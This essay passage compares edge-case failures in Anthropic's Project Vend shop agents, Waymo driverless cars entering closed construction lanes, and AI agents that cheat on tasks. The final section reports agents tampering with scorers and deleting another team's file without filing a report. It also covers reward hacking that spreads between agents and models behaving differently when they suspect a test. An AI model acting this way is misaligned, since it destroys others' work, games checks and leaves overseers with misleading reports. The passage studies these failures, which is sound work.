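Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed several things besides the model, so the improvement can't be credited to a better model alone. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for an item, and a database kept track of customers. New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request,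 which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credit. It also approved requests for leniency toward a customer about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

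An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. They cancelled the deal after another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958, bans such contracts. The Act is a popular curiosity, so the agents' training data may well have included it, but nobody asked them about it before the deal. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself.

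These edge cases involved laws, wages and votes, so sight or touch would have added little. They came from customers who were trying to make the shop fail, so they don't show how often an ordinary shop would have such trouble. They are useful because they are varied. A forecast from test queries can miss kinds of requests that the test doesn't include, and an office full of people came up with requests, such as onion futures, that a test might not include.

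### Driverless cars in closed lanes

The software in Waymo's driverless taxis steers and brakes using readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors. It is not a language model and doesn't depend on anyone's description of the road, so the access argument gives no reason to expect these cars to fail in edge cases.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving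 in its other markets.

The same kind of failure had already happened in spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, in July, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

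If a car fails to recognise the zone, the problem is perception, though not necessarily the sensors. The cars in May passed between the cones, which suggests that the software had detected them as objects to avoid. Detecting cones is not enough to recognise a zone, because the meaning of a row of cones is a convention, which people learn from an instructor or a handbook. If a car recognises the zone but enters anyway because its software prioritises something else, the software has the relevant information but gives it too little weight. This is closer to the error of the language models that registered the need for a car at the car wash but still recommended walking.

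By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had new software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when in doubt. Waymo also made it easier for staff to assist a car remotely, and took steps to identify planned closures in advance. Although the cars sense the road directly, the remedy relied partly on help from people and on road information that the cars' sensors had not collected. The cars entered another closure four months later. In late November Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals, which the cars did not always obey. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes when it filed that recall, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo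 filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

None of this shows that the cars are dangerous on average. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271.3 million miles that the cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, that comes to

0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 crashes, against 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023,

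or 82% fewer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06.

Unlike collections of incident reports, the 82% figure has a denominator, but it doesn't measure the problem on the freeway. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, not freeways, and a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. To know how often the cars mishandle a closure, we would need to know how many they passed correctly, which Waymo's recall report doesn't give.

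The average also hides differences between situations. Among crashes with injuries, the cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and a careful car can still be hit from behind. A system with good perception can therefore be much safer than people overall and still fail in a situation that most people handle easily. After April, people could predict that closures would cause trouble, but not which car would enter which closure.

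### Agents that cheat

A software agent also has direct access to its surroundings, which are the files it works on. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

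On the same set of scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, so even knowing a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it will cheat. The gap is more likely to come from differences in training, because a developer who doesn't catch cheating during reinforcement learning will end up rewarding it. A lack of contact with the physical world can't explain the gap, since none of the models had a body.

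The lowest rate shows that today's methods can make cheating rare in these scenarios, but it isn't an estimate for everyday use, where the mix of situations is different. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so a rate of 0.8% probably rests on very few cheating runs, and repeating the test could easily double or halve it. Graders can also miss cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases.

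Models also sometimes suspect that a situation is a test, as Gemini 3 suspected a trick when Karpathy showed it the date. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its observed behaviour is a weaker guide to how it will behave in real use. An agent might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or take more liberties because it concludes that the files and the other team aren't real.

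An agent's surroundings also affect its behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

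The habit carried over to new problems. On a fresh task with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had once seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of the others did. A developer who tested agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team, but someone who knew what each agent had seen could predict much of the cheating. The agents had plenty of information about their surroundings, and in this case seeing more of what their teammates did made them behave worse.
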